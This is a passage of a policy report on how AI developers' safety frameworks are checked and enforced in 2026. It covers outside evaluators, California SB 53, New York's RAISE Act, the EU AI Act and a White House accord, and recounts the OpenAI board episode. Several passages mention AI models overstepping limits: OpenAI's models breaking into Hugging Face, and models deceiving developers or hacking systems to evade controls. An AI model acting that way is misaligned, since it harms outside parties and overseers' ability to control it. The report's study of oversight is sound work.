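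### How much assurance a check provides

People who hear that a company has been "audited" may assume the auditor checked far more than they did. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded an institute called AVERI to promote AI auditing. In January 2026, he and colleagues there proposed addressing this misunderstanding with four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

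At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and depend largely on what the company gives them. At higher levels, they need wider access and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, they would check continuously, and their conclusions would hold up even if the company tried to deceive them. Brundage and his colleagues recommend the lowest level as a minimum for frontier developers and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

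METR's November assessment probably went beyond the minimum, since its staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed employees and looked at the company as a whole. But it was far below the top level, because METR used data that Anthropic supplied and had acknowledged after its 2025 pilot that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

The difference matters most for a pause. A company can show good faith by giving outsiders fairly modest access. But if rivals were to stop training in reliance on each other's promises, as Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki have both proposed in some form, each would need confidence that the others weren't cheating. That would require verification close to the top of the scale, which no one has built yet.

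### Objections to the evaluators

The most obvious problem, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, is that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic admits that pooled industry funding or government funding would be better. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation, and Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. An evaluator with that much at stake may hesitate to conclude that its client's models are too dangerous to use.

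Companies pay their financial auditors too, and people generally find those audits useful. But financial auditors work to established standards, and regulators can punish them for a careless audit. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Until they do, it will be hard to tell a lenient evaluator from one that found nothing wrong.

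METR avoids the payment problem better than Accenture does. It relies on donations and accepts no fees from the companies it evaluates. In six months, it raised donation commitments of about $71 million. It does accept free access to the companies' models, and much of its work would be impossible without that access.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, largely because of this dependence. Gyges argues that METR isn't really independent, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw altogether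 if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers exclude current partners and housemates, but not former ones or close friends.

Since Gyges wrote in September, METR has published findings that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. In the same month that Anthropic planned to sell its shares, METR said that the company's public Risk Report understated the acceleration. This is good evidence that METR will criticise its host, but it is a weaker test than it looks, because investors may be pleased to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. A harder test would come if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release while Anthropic was preparing to release it.

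Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. METR has never claimed to have it, and in earlier years it publicly denied being an auditor or providing meaningful oversight. Its staff are best seen as well-placed witnesses who can tell the board, the Trust and the public things they would otherwise not know. Whether anything happens then depends on the people they tell. Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size, so they have to choose what to look at, and someone who wanted to hide something would have plenty of places to do it.

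More access wouldn't solve every problem, because the tests are immature. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. At least for now, METR's redacted evidence means that nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat the analysis.

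Confidentiality is the hardest objection to answer, because Anthropic's reason for the redactions is partly about safety. If METR published exactly how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, rivals could copy the methods and speed up the race that worries METR. Evaluators can also leak information by accident. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

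A partial solution is to show the full evidence privately to a few people who can act on it. Anthropic's trustees could ask for a private external review. Mowshowitz, taking up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the whole assessment. Lawmakers might not understand all of it, but unlike METR, they could change what the company is allowed to do.

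## Laws and government agreements that make frameworks enforceable

METR can only report that a developer has broken a promise, but California's attorney general can penalise the developer. Since 1 January 2026, the state's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks. New York will impose almost the same duty from 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act instead sets duties that apply whatever a company has promised.

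### What California requires

California first considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California Assembly analysis calls SB 53 much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) imposes its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish and comply with a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use.

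The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The public can't request these summaries.

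SB 53 requires a developer to follow its current framework but lets it change that framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve it. If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been its framework under SB 53 in February 2026, Anthropic could still have dropped its pause commitment, because it published the new text and its reasons on time.

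Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can incur a penalty by breaking its framework, failing to publish a required document, failing to report a serious incident, or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The act gives no official the power to halt a training run or withdraw a model.

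Two of SB 53's definitions leave large gaps. The first defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including reinforcement learning and other later training. According to Faisal, Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer calculations than that. If its figures count all the training, those models aren't "frontier models", however capable they are, and the framework that the law requires from Anthropic need not cover them. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definition by 1 January 2027.

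The other gap is in incident reporting. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most of the definition covers only cases where someone has already been hurt or a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. No injuries were reported when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI probably had to report the attack only if the models' behaviour counted as this kind of deception.

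### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted before Governor Kathy Hochul had decided whether to sign it. She signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it even closer to SB 53. The original bill would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The amendments removed the ban and cut the largest fine to $3 million, leaving developers with a duty to follow their own frameworks.

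It kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the Act probably covers many models that SB 53 does not.

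A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't follow the code must show that they meet the duties in another adequate way.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer publishes | Its framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Summaries of its framework and model reports where these help to reduce risk; the EU's AI Office gets the full texts |
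| Whether it must follow its framework | Yes | Yes | Signatories of the code undertake to; everyone must meet the act's own duties |
| How it can change the framework | Publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days | Much the same | Signatories send the new text to the AI Office within five business days |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through the AI Office |
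| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |

The code also contains something close to a pause commitment. Signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They write the criteria and make the judgement themselves, as they do under their own frameworks, but they have to explain that judgement to a regulator that can inspect the model.

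### One skipped test under each law

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before each new model is released, outside experts will test its ability to help with biological weapons. The experts are busy until April 2027, and the developer releases its model on 1 March without the test.

In California, a developer that skips a test its framework requires faces a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the framework. By the day it releases the model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments and of outsiders' involvement in them. An honest summary would help the attorney general find the violation, and falsely claiming that the test took place would be a second violation.

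A more careful developer might delete the promise on 28 February, release the model on 1 March, and publish the new framework and its reasons by 30 March. The attorney general could argue that the old version still applied on 1 March, because it was the only one the public could see. SB 53 doesn't settle which version applied. If the developer won the argument, it could legally skip the test and tell the public four weeks later.

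New York's attorney general could bring a separate case over the same release and seek up to $1 million for a first violation. New York would have had no case if the release had happened in December 2026.

In the European Union, a developer that signed the code would normally have to send the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market. The report must cover the developer's evaluations, so officials could notice the missing test. They could ask for more information, evaluate the model themselves, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Deleting the promise beforehand wouldn't help the developer much, because the act requires adequate evaluation anyway. The developer could still argue that its other tests were adequate without the outside experts.

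Of the three, only European regulators have an explicit power to take the model off the market, and that power applies only within the EU, so the developer could keep selling it in America.

### The fines compared with revenue

Anthropic earned $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or about $185 million a day. At that rate, the company takes about eight minutes to bring in $1 million, the largest penalty California can impose for one violation, and about 23 minutes to bring in New York's $3 million.

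California's penalty would therefore do little to deter a company that cared only about money. If a new model brought in $500 million a month and a test would delay it by half a month, skipping the test would be worth roughly $250 million in earlier sales. The attorney general would have to prove 250 violations for the penalties to match that. SB 53 doesn't specify whether one untested release counts as one violation, or one per day or per customer.

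The European limit is much higher. A company that matched Anthropic's last quarter for four quarters would have a yearly turnover of $68 billion, and 3% of that is about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue. The limit is based on turnover in the previous financial year, so it would be lower for a fast-growing company, but still large enough to take seriously.

Developers may fear a lawsuit by California's attorney general for reasons other than the fine. The attorney general could demand internal documents in the lawsuit, and a finding that a company broke its own safety rules could drive away customers or influence other lawsuits. These effects are hard to estimate because there appears to have been no public enforcement action under SB 53 yet.

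### Which document the law enforces

Anthropic writes in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". These include its Frontier Compliance Framework, published shortly before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI also keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its better-known Preparedness Framework. These lesser-known documents are therefore the better place to look for commitments that a court might enforce.

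Suppose the policy promises a Risk Report every six months and the compliance framework doesn't. If Anthropic published no Risk Report for a year, it would have broken its policy but could argue that it had complied with SB 53.

The attorney general might reply that the label doesn't matter. California defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy looks a lot like that. Anthropic could answer that the act requires one framework, which it has published, and that "catastrophic risk" has a different meaning in its policy. Anthropic's argument seems somewhat stronger, but no court appears to have considered the question.

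The ban on false statements is broader, because it covers anything a developer publishes about catastrophic risk or its management of that risk. If Anthropic wrote in a Risk Report that it had tested a safeguard when it hadn't, it could be liable even if the report had nothing to do with its compliance framework. The ban wouldn't cover every misleading statement. METR criticised Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 for understating how much the company's progress had accelerated, but the report's wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it would probably qualify as a reasonable statement made in good faith. The statement was also about the pace of research, whereas SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths and damage.

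Keeping a voluntary policy separate from its legally enforceable framework lets a company set ambitious goals without worrying that each missed target will lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic's roadmap gave one of its goals only moderate odds of success, and the company might have set less ambitious goals if the state could have fined it for failing. But the public may then give a company credit for promises the state can't enforce.

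### Whether enforcement rewards vague promises

If the state fines developers only for breaking their own promises, developers have a reason to promise less. For example, one developer might promise that three outside teams will each test every model for 20 days, while another promises to "involve outside experts where appropriate". Both have described their approach to outside assessment. If each then gives one outside team a week to test its next model, only the first has clearly broken its framework, and its lawyers will probably suggest adopting the second developer's wording.

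Under SB 53, a developer also commits a violation if its framework isn't a "compliant document". A framework that never explained how the company identifies dangerous models would fail this requirement. Still, the act requires a developer only to describe its approach to each topic. It doesn't set a minimum number of tests, require any particular safeguard or specify a level of risk at which the developer must pause, so a short, honest description of a weak approach would probably comply.

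The best-known accusation under SB 53 shows how much vague wording can help a developer. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appeared to require safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before the company deployed a model at that level internally on a large scale, and the group said OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

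OpenAI responded that it was confident it had complied, Fortune reported. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work autonomously for long periods, which OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. The Midas Project's reading was more natural, since the rule didn't include the condition about autonomy. But OpenAI wrote the rule and could explain what it had meant. A judge wouldn't have to accept that explanation, though ambiguity makes a case slower and riskier to bring, and the attorney general has many other uses for a limited budget.

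Enforcement still has some value. SB 53 gave OpenAI a legal reason to defend its interpretation in public, when it could otherwise have ignored the complaint. Specific promises may also help developers win customers and score better on outside scorecards. The European approach addresses the problem more directly. It requires adequate evaluation from everyone, so a developer gains less by promising little. It takes more work to run, because the regulator has to judge what counts as adequate.

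### Legal protection for employees who report violations

Attorneys general will usually need insiders to tell them about a violation. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting concerns, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. Covered employees are those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The act also bans contracts that prevent such reports.

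The protection depends on whom the employee tells. The act lists the attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't list journalists, METR or other outside safety organisations, so an employee who sent them the same information would need protection from another law.

An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. This higher standard would make it harder for a company to invent an excuse for firing someone. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees.

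SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made a report. Developers must share the reports with their directors and officers each quarter, except anyone the employee has accused. This partly fixes a weakness in Anthropic's own policy, which has no special rule for complaints about the chief executive.

These rules might have mattered before the Hugging Face attack. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before it. The rules could have protected a safety employee who took such a concern to a manager, if the employee reasonably believed the danger met the legal definition of catastrophic. The new rules protect other employees less, but California's general whistleblower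 law protects anyone who reports a suspected legal violation to the government. Because SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its framework, that older law now also covers reports of broken frameworks.

### Whether Washington can override the states

Congress can override state AI laws but hasn't done so yet. SB 53, by its own terms, doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. According to Common Dreams, the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, and a Republican congressman, Michael Baumgartner, then introduced a bill for a temporary ban. The White House (2026) has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, but it was still a proposal in July 2026. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse.

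The administration has also tried to weaken state laws without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, though an executive order can't repeal a state law. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has proposed a policy statement warning that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state laws. The proposal is a bigger threat to laws about what models produce than to SB 53, which deals with frameworks, reports and employees.

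California's SB 53 therefore appeared to remain enforceable in early December 2026. But even if Congress does nothing, the act doesn't apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. For example, a defence contract that required secrecy about a model might excuse the developer from publishing some of the information the act covers.

### Deception law

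Federal law already prohibits companies from deceiving consumers, including about AI. The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable people and that it mattered to their choices. A developer that falsely advertises that independent experts test every model may have broken the law, even in a state with no AI statute.

The FTC has used this method for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2012 it settled with Facebook over claims that the company had misled users about privacy. The FTC later concluded that Facebook had broken the resulting order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so the early stages of such a case have much less force.

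Safety frameworks are harder for the FTC to enforce than privacy policies. Few customers read them, and a developer could argue that its rules for pausing didn't lead anyone to buy a subscription. A framework that consists mostly of "we aim to" statements also contains few claims that the FTC could prove false. The FTC's strongest cases would probably involve simple factual statements that businesses rely on, such as a claim that the developer has tested a particular safeguard.

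In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has said the investigation could be expensive and might force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC has not publicly alleged that either company broke its framework, but documents of this kind would show whether a developer's public claims about safety matched what its staff knew.

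People harmed by a model can also sue under ordinary laws. Duball reports on a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco. The plaintiffs allege that the Hugging Face attack violated California's computer fraud law, and they argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying that its models acted autonomously. They don't have to prove that OpenAI broke a promise, and the damages could exceed SB 53's penalties, but such a suit can only begin after the harm.

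### Statements to investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is subject to the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable for material falsehoods and misleading omissions in the document it uses to sell shares. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. Lawyers for the company, its directors and the banks therefore have a reason to check what the document says about the company's safety rules.

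Legal liability may help explain why Anthropic used an amendment to this filing to announce that it had met its threshold for automated research. If the company had sold shares while hiding a fact investors considered important, it would have risked a very expensive lawsuit. Announcing it late under its voluntary policy would have had much milder consequences.

The law punishes false statements more readily than broken promises. Suppose a developer writes in its prospectus, "We test every model before release." If it had already skipped a test, the statement was false and investors may have a claim. If it skips its first test six months later, the statement was true when investors bought their shares, so they would have to rely on the developer's later statements. Under the main anti-fraud rule, they would also have to prove that the developer misled them knowingly or recklessly.

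Investors can also recover money only for losses. If a developer skips a test, releases a popular model early and its shares rise, investors have lost nothing. They might have a claim if the model later caused a disaster and the share price fell, but by then it would be too late for the test to help prevent the disaster.

Companies can protect themselves under securities law by disclosing more of their risks, without reducing them. Anthropic's prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). An investor who had read that warning could hardly complain that the company had hidden the danger. Securities law is therefore better at getting a developer to disclose that it has crossed a threshold than at making it stop there.

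### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short agreement known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of its text, which requires each company to set up four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways"
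2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. an outside auditor or evaluator who independently assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find

The layers resemble banks' risk controls and could catch many broken promises. If a developer skipped a promised test, the internal team should notice, the auditor might confirm it, and the directors would hear about it from someone other than the chief executive. But the accord sets no capability threshold and never requires a developer to pause. A committee could also decide that the company had "remediated" the problem by running the test after release.

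The accord also doesn't specify a penalty. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Duball found that the White House hadn't announced a way to enforce it. The signatories wrote only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials from Trump's AI task force met with the companies. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. It must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording for the last layer is weaker, with companies saying they "will aim to have" a board committee meet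 to review compliance by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The companies may hire their auditors a month before they have standards to audit against, which is a little odd. Stan also points out that no deadline requires the auditors to finish. A company could meet every deadline by signing a contract, writing a policy and holding a meeting, before anyone had checked whether its controls worked.

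The accord doesn't define an independent committee either, at least in the passages quoted in news reports. The meaning of "independent" could therefore be disputed at a company like Anthropic, which is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and so is exempt from some of the usual requirements for independent directors.

### What "morally binding" adds

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can order a company to keep a moral obligation, and no one can collect a fine for breaking one. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, dismissed the accord in an interview, calling self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). The accord's supporters disagree about how much it achieved. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David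 Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The agreement does add political pressure. Each company leader signed it personally beside President Trump, whose government buys AI and influences exports, energy projects and antitrust cases. A company that would quietly amend its own framework might still hesitate to embarrass him. But this pressure depends heavily on what Trump wants, and he has opposed new AI safety laws and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". A long pause might well annoy him more than a skipped audit.

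The accord also gives six competitors the same basic duties. If they all keep their word, a developer that hires an auditor has less reason to worry that its rivals are saving money by not hiring one. This helps with fairly cheap measures such as audits, but much less with a costly pause, which none of them promised.

Other laws could make parts of the accord enforceable. If a company falsely tells customers that an independent auditor has approved its controls, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. If a company writes the four layers into its framework under SB 53, California can penalise it for ignoring them. SB 53 already requires a developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the six companies agreed to meet regularly to develop such practices. But each company would still decide how much of the accord to put in its framework, and could later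 remove it by publishing the change and its reasons within 30 days.

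## How unexplained decisions affect credibility

California requires a large developer to publish its reasons when it materially changes its framework, but not when it pauses a model, dismisses an executive or splits up a safety team. Outsiders often learn of such decisions but not the reasons for them, so they can't tell whether the company applied a rule or used its discretion.

Suppose a developer delays a model by a month without saying why. The framework may have required the delay because the safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive may have felt uneasy, or the company may have run short of chips. These delays look the same from outside, but only the first shows that the framework constrains the company. A delay caused by the chief executive's unease is evidence about one person, who may feel differently next time.

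A useful explanation identifies the rule, the evidence and the person who decided, and gives outsiders something to check later. If a developer writes that it released a model because its filters stopped 99% of attacks, a reviewer can test the figure. The company may also face a penalty in California if it made the figure up, a risk it would avoid by giving no reason.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

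OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and gave almost no explanation. The dismissal is the best available evidence of what happens when an AI company's directors try to overrule its chief executive, although the dispute wasn't about a pause.

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a commercial business. On Thursday 16 November, four of its six directors signed a document dismissing Sam Altman, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

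OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal the next day. The board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work, and had lost confidence in him. The board gave no example of anything he had concealed or misstated. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and wrote that it expected "a seamless transition".

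The company's president, Greg Brockman, quit in protest. Murati tried to rehire Altman (Fortune, 2023), and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, an outsider. In a second statement on Sunday, the board accused Altman of a "lack of transparency" and called his removal the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to accept the offer.

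On 21 November OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* attributes his return to pressure from employees and investors, and notes that all but one of the original directors lost their seats; the exception was D'Angelo.

### What the law firm's review settled

The new board set up a committee of two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, to oversee a review of these events. They chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, according to OpenAI (2023). Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so they may not have been neutral about whether that deal was a good idea.

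WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry, advance warning to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. They had not expected to destabilise the company.

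WilmerHale blamed a breakdown in trust, but Fortune (2024) noted that the summary of its review didn't explain what had caused the breakdown. The firm's verdict also didn't address whether Altman had misled the directors, which was the question most outsiders had. A board may reasonably dismiss a chief executive for conduct that doesn't require dismissal.

Accounts differ on whether WilmerHale wrote a report. OODAloop (2024) reported that the lawyers had submitted one, but Tech Brew, citing a New Yorker investigation, reported that the review never produced a written report. OpenAI wrote only that the lawyers had briefed the committee several times.

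### What came out later

Toner discussed the dismissal in an interview published in May 2024. She said the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and that Altman had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" whenever they raised a concern (Fortune, 2024).

Much more came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Toner testified that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things", according to the Daily Journal. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to RTÉ. He put the evidence in a 52-page memo and sent it only to the independent directors, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

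Murati had supplied Sutskever with much of his material. She testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

At least one allegation was about safety. AInauten's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, a short news summary, reports her testimony that Altman falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't have to go before OpenAI's deployment safety board. This is hard to reconcile with WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". Both could be true if the directors objected mainly to dishonesty, including alleged dishonesty about a safety review. But a reader of WilmerHale's finding would probably have concluded that safety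 had nothing to do with the dismissal. Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related".

Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that Musk lost the case, but the case wasn't about Altman's dismissal, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about him.

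### Why the dismissal lasted only five days

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. WilmerHale accepted this, and so did David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour. Schizer testified that a nonprofit's board may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission. But the directors couldn't make the staff keep working for OpenAI or stop Microsoft from hiring them, and the nonprofit would have had little left to control if the researchers had gone.

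OpenAI's board hurt its credibility by not explaining in detail why it fired Sam Altman. Ronan Farrow, who investigated the firing for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman won over investors partly by arguing that the board had fired him for something "vaporous". The board's lack of transparency helped him make that argument. Most employees also had to choose a side within a weekend. They knew Altman and had built a successful company with him, and the directors were asking them to accept an accusation without details.

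Still, the board's silence can't explain why the people who knew the most about its reasons changed sides. Murati had provided much of the evidence, but she was the first to sign the employees' letter. Sutskever wrote the memo and voted for the dismissal, and he signed the letter too. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision before she would serve as interim chief executive. Toner thought Murati's own support would have legitimized it.

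Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft's offer meant they could threaten to leave at little risk to themselves.

A fuller statement might not have been very persuasive. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" with no single cause, and Farrow and Marantz reached a similar conclusion after speaking to more than a hundred people. A long list of small deceptions can be a good reason to distrust someone, but each one sounds minor and has an innocent explanation.

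The board's silence probably lost it the support of people who were undecided, but it was only part of the reason for the reversal. The directors might have gained more by completing an inquiry, securing Murati's public support and warning Microsoft before announcing anything.

This matters for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's safety committee, because both ultimately rely on directors who may have to dismiss a chief executive. Ordering a short delay is much easier, since employees don't have to choose between the board and a leader they like. The OpenAI committee's two formal requests for delay apparently caused no revolt.

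### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI had just dealt with its models' attack on Hugging Face. About a week after the reported disbanding, the company concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

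*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

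Both sides say that senior staff in existing teams now handle particular subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, but they disagree about whether a group organised this way is still a team. Calcalist reports that OpenAI presented the change as a way to integrate safety more deeply into development.

A biologist who works beside the people training a model could notice a problem earlier than a separate team that sees the model near the end. But the biologist may also find it harder to criticise the model, and Constantin worries that no single team now sees the whole picture. To judge which effect is larger, an outsider would need to know how many people worked on preparedness before and after the change, who writes the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group, and who can insist on more testing.

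OpenAI could have announced most of this in July. It didn't publicly name the executive in charge of the work until it denied the report. (Constantin admits she should have asked the company for comment before publishing.) People were already looking for signs that OpenAI cared less about safety. In July, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head of safety. The head of ethics then left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Each departure may have had an ordinary explanation, but when the company doesn't give one, outsiders tend to interpret the departures together.

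### Late documents and quiet changes

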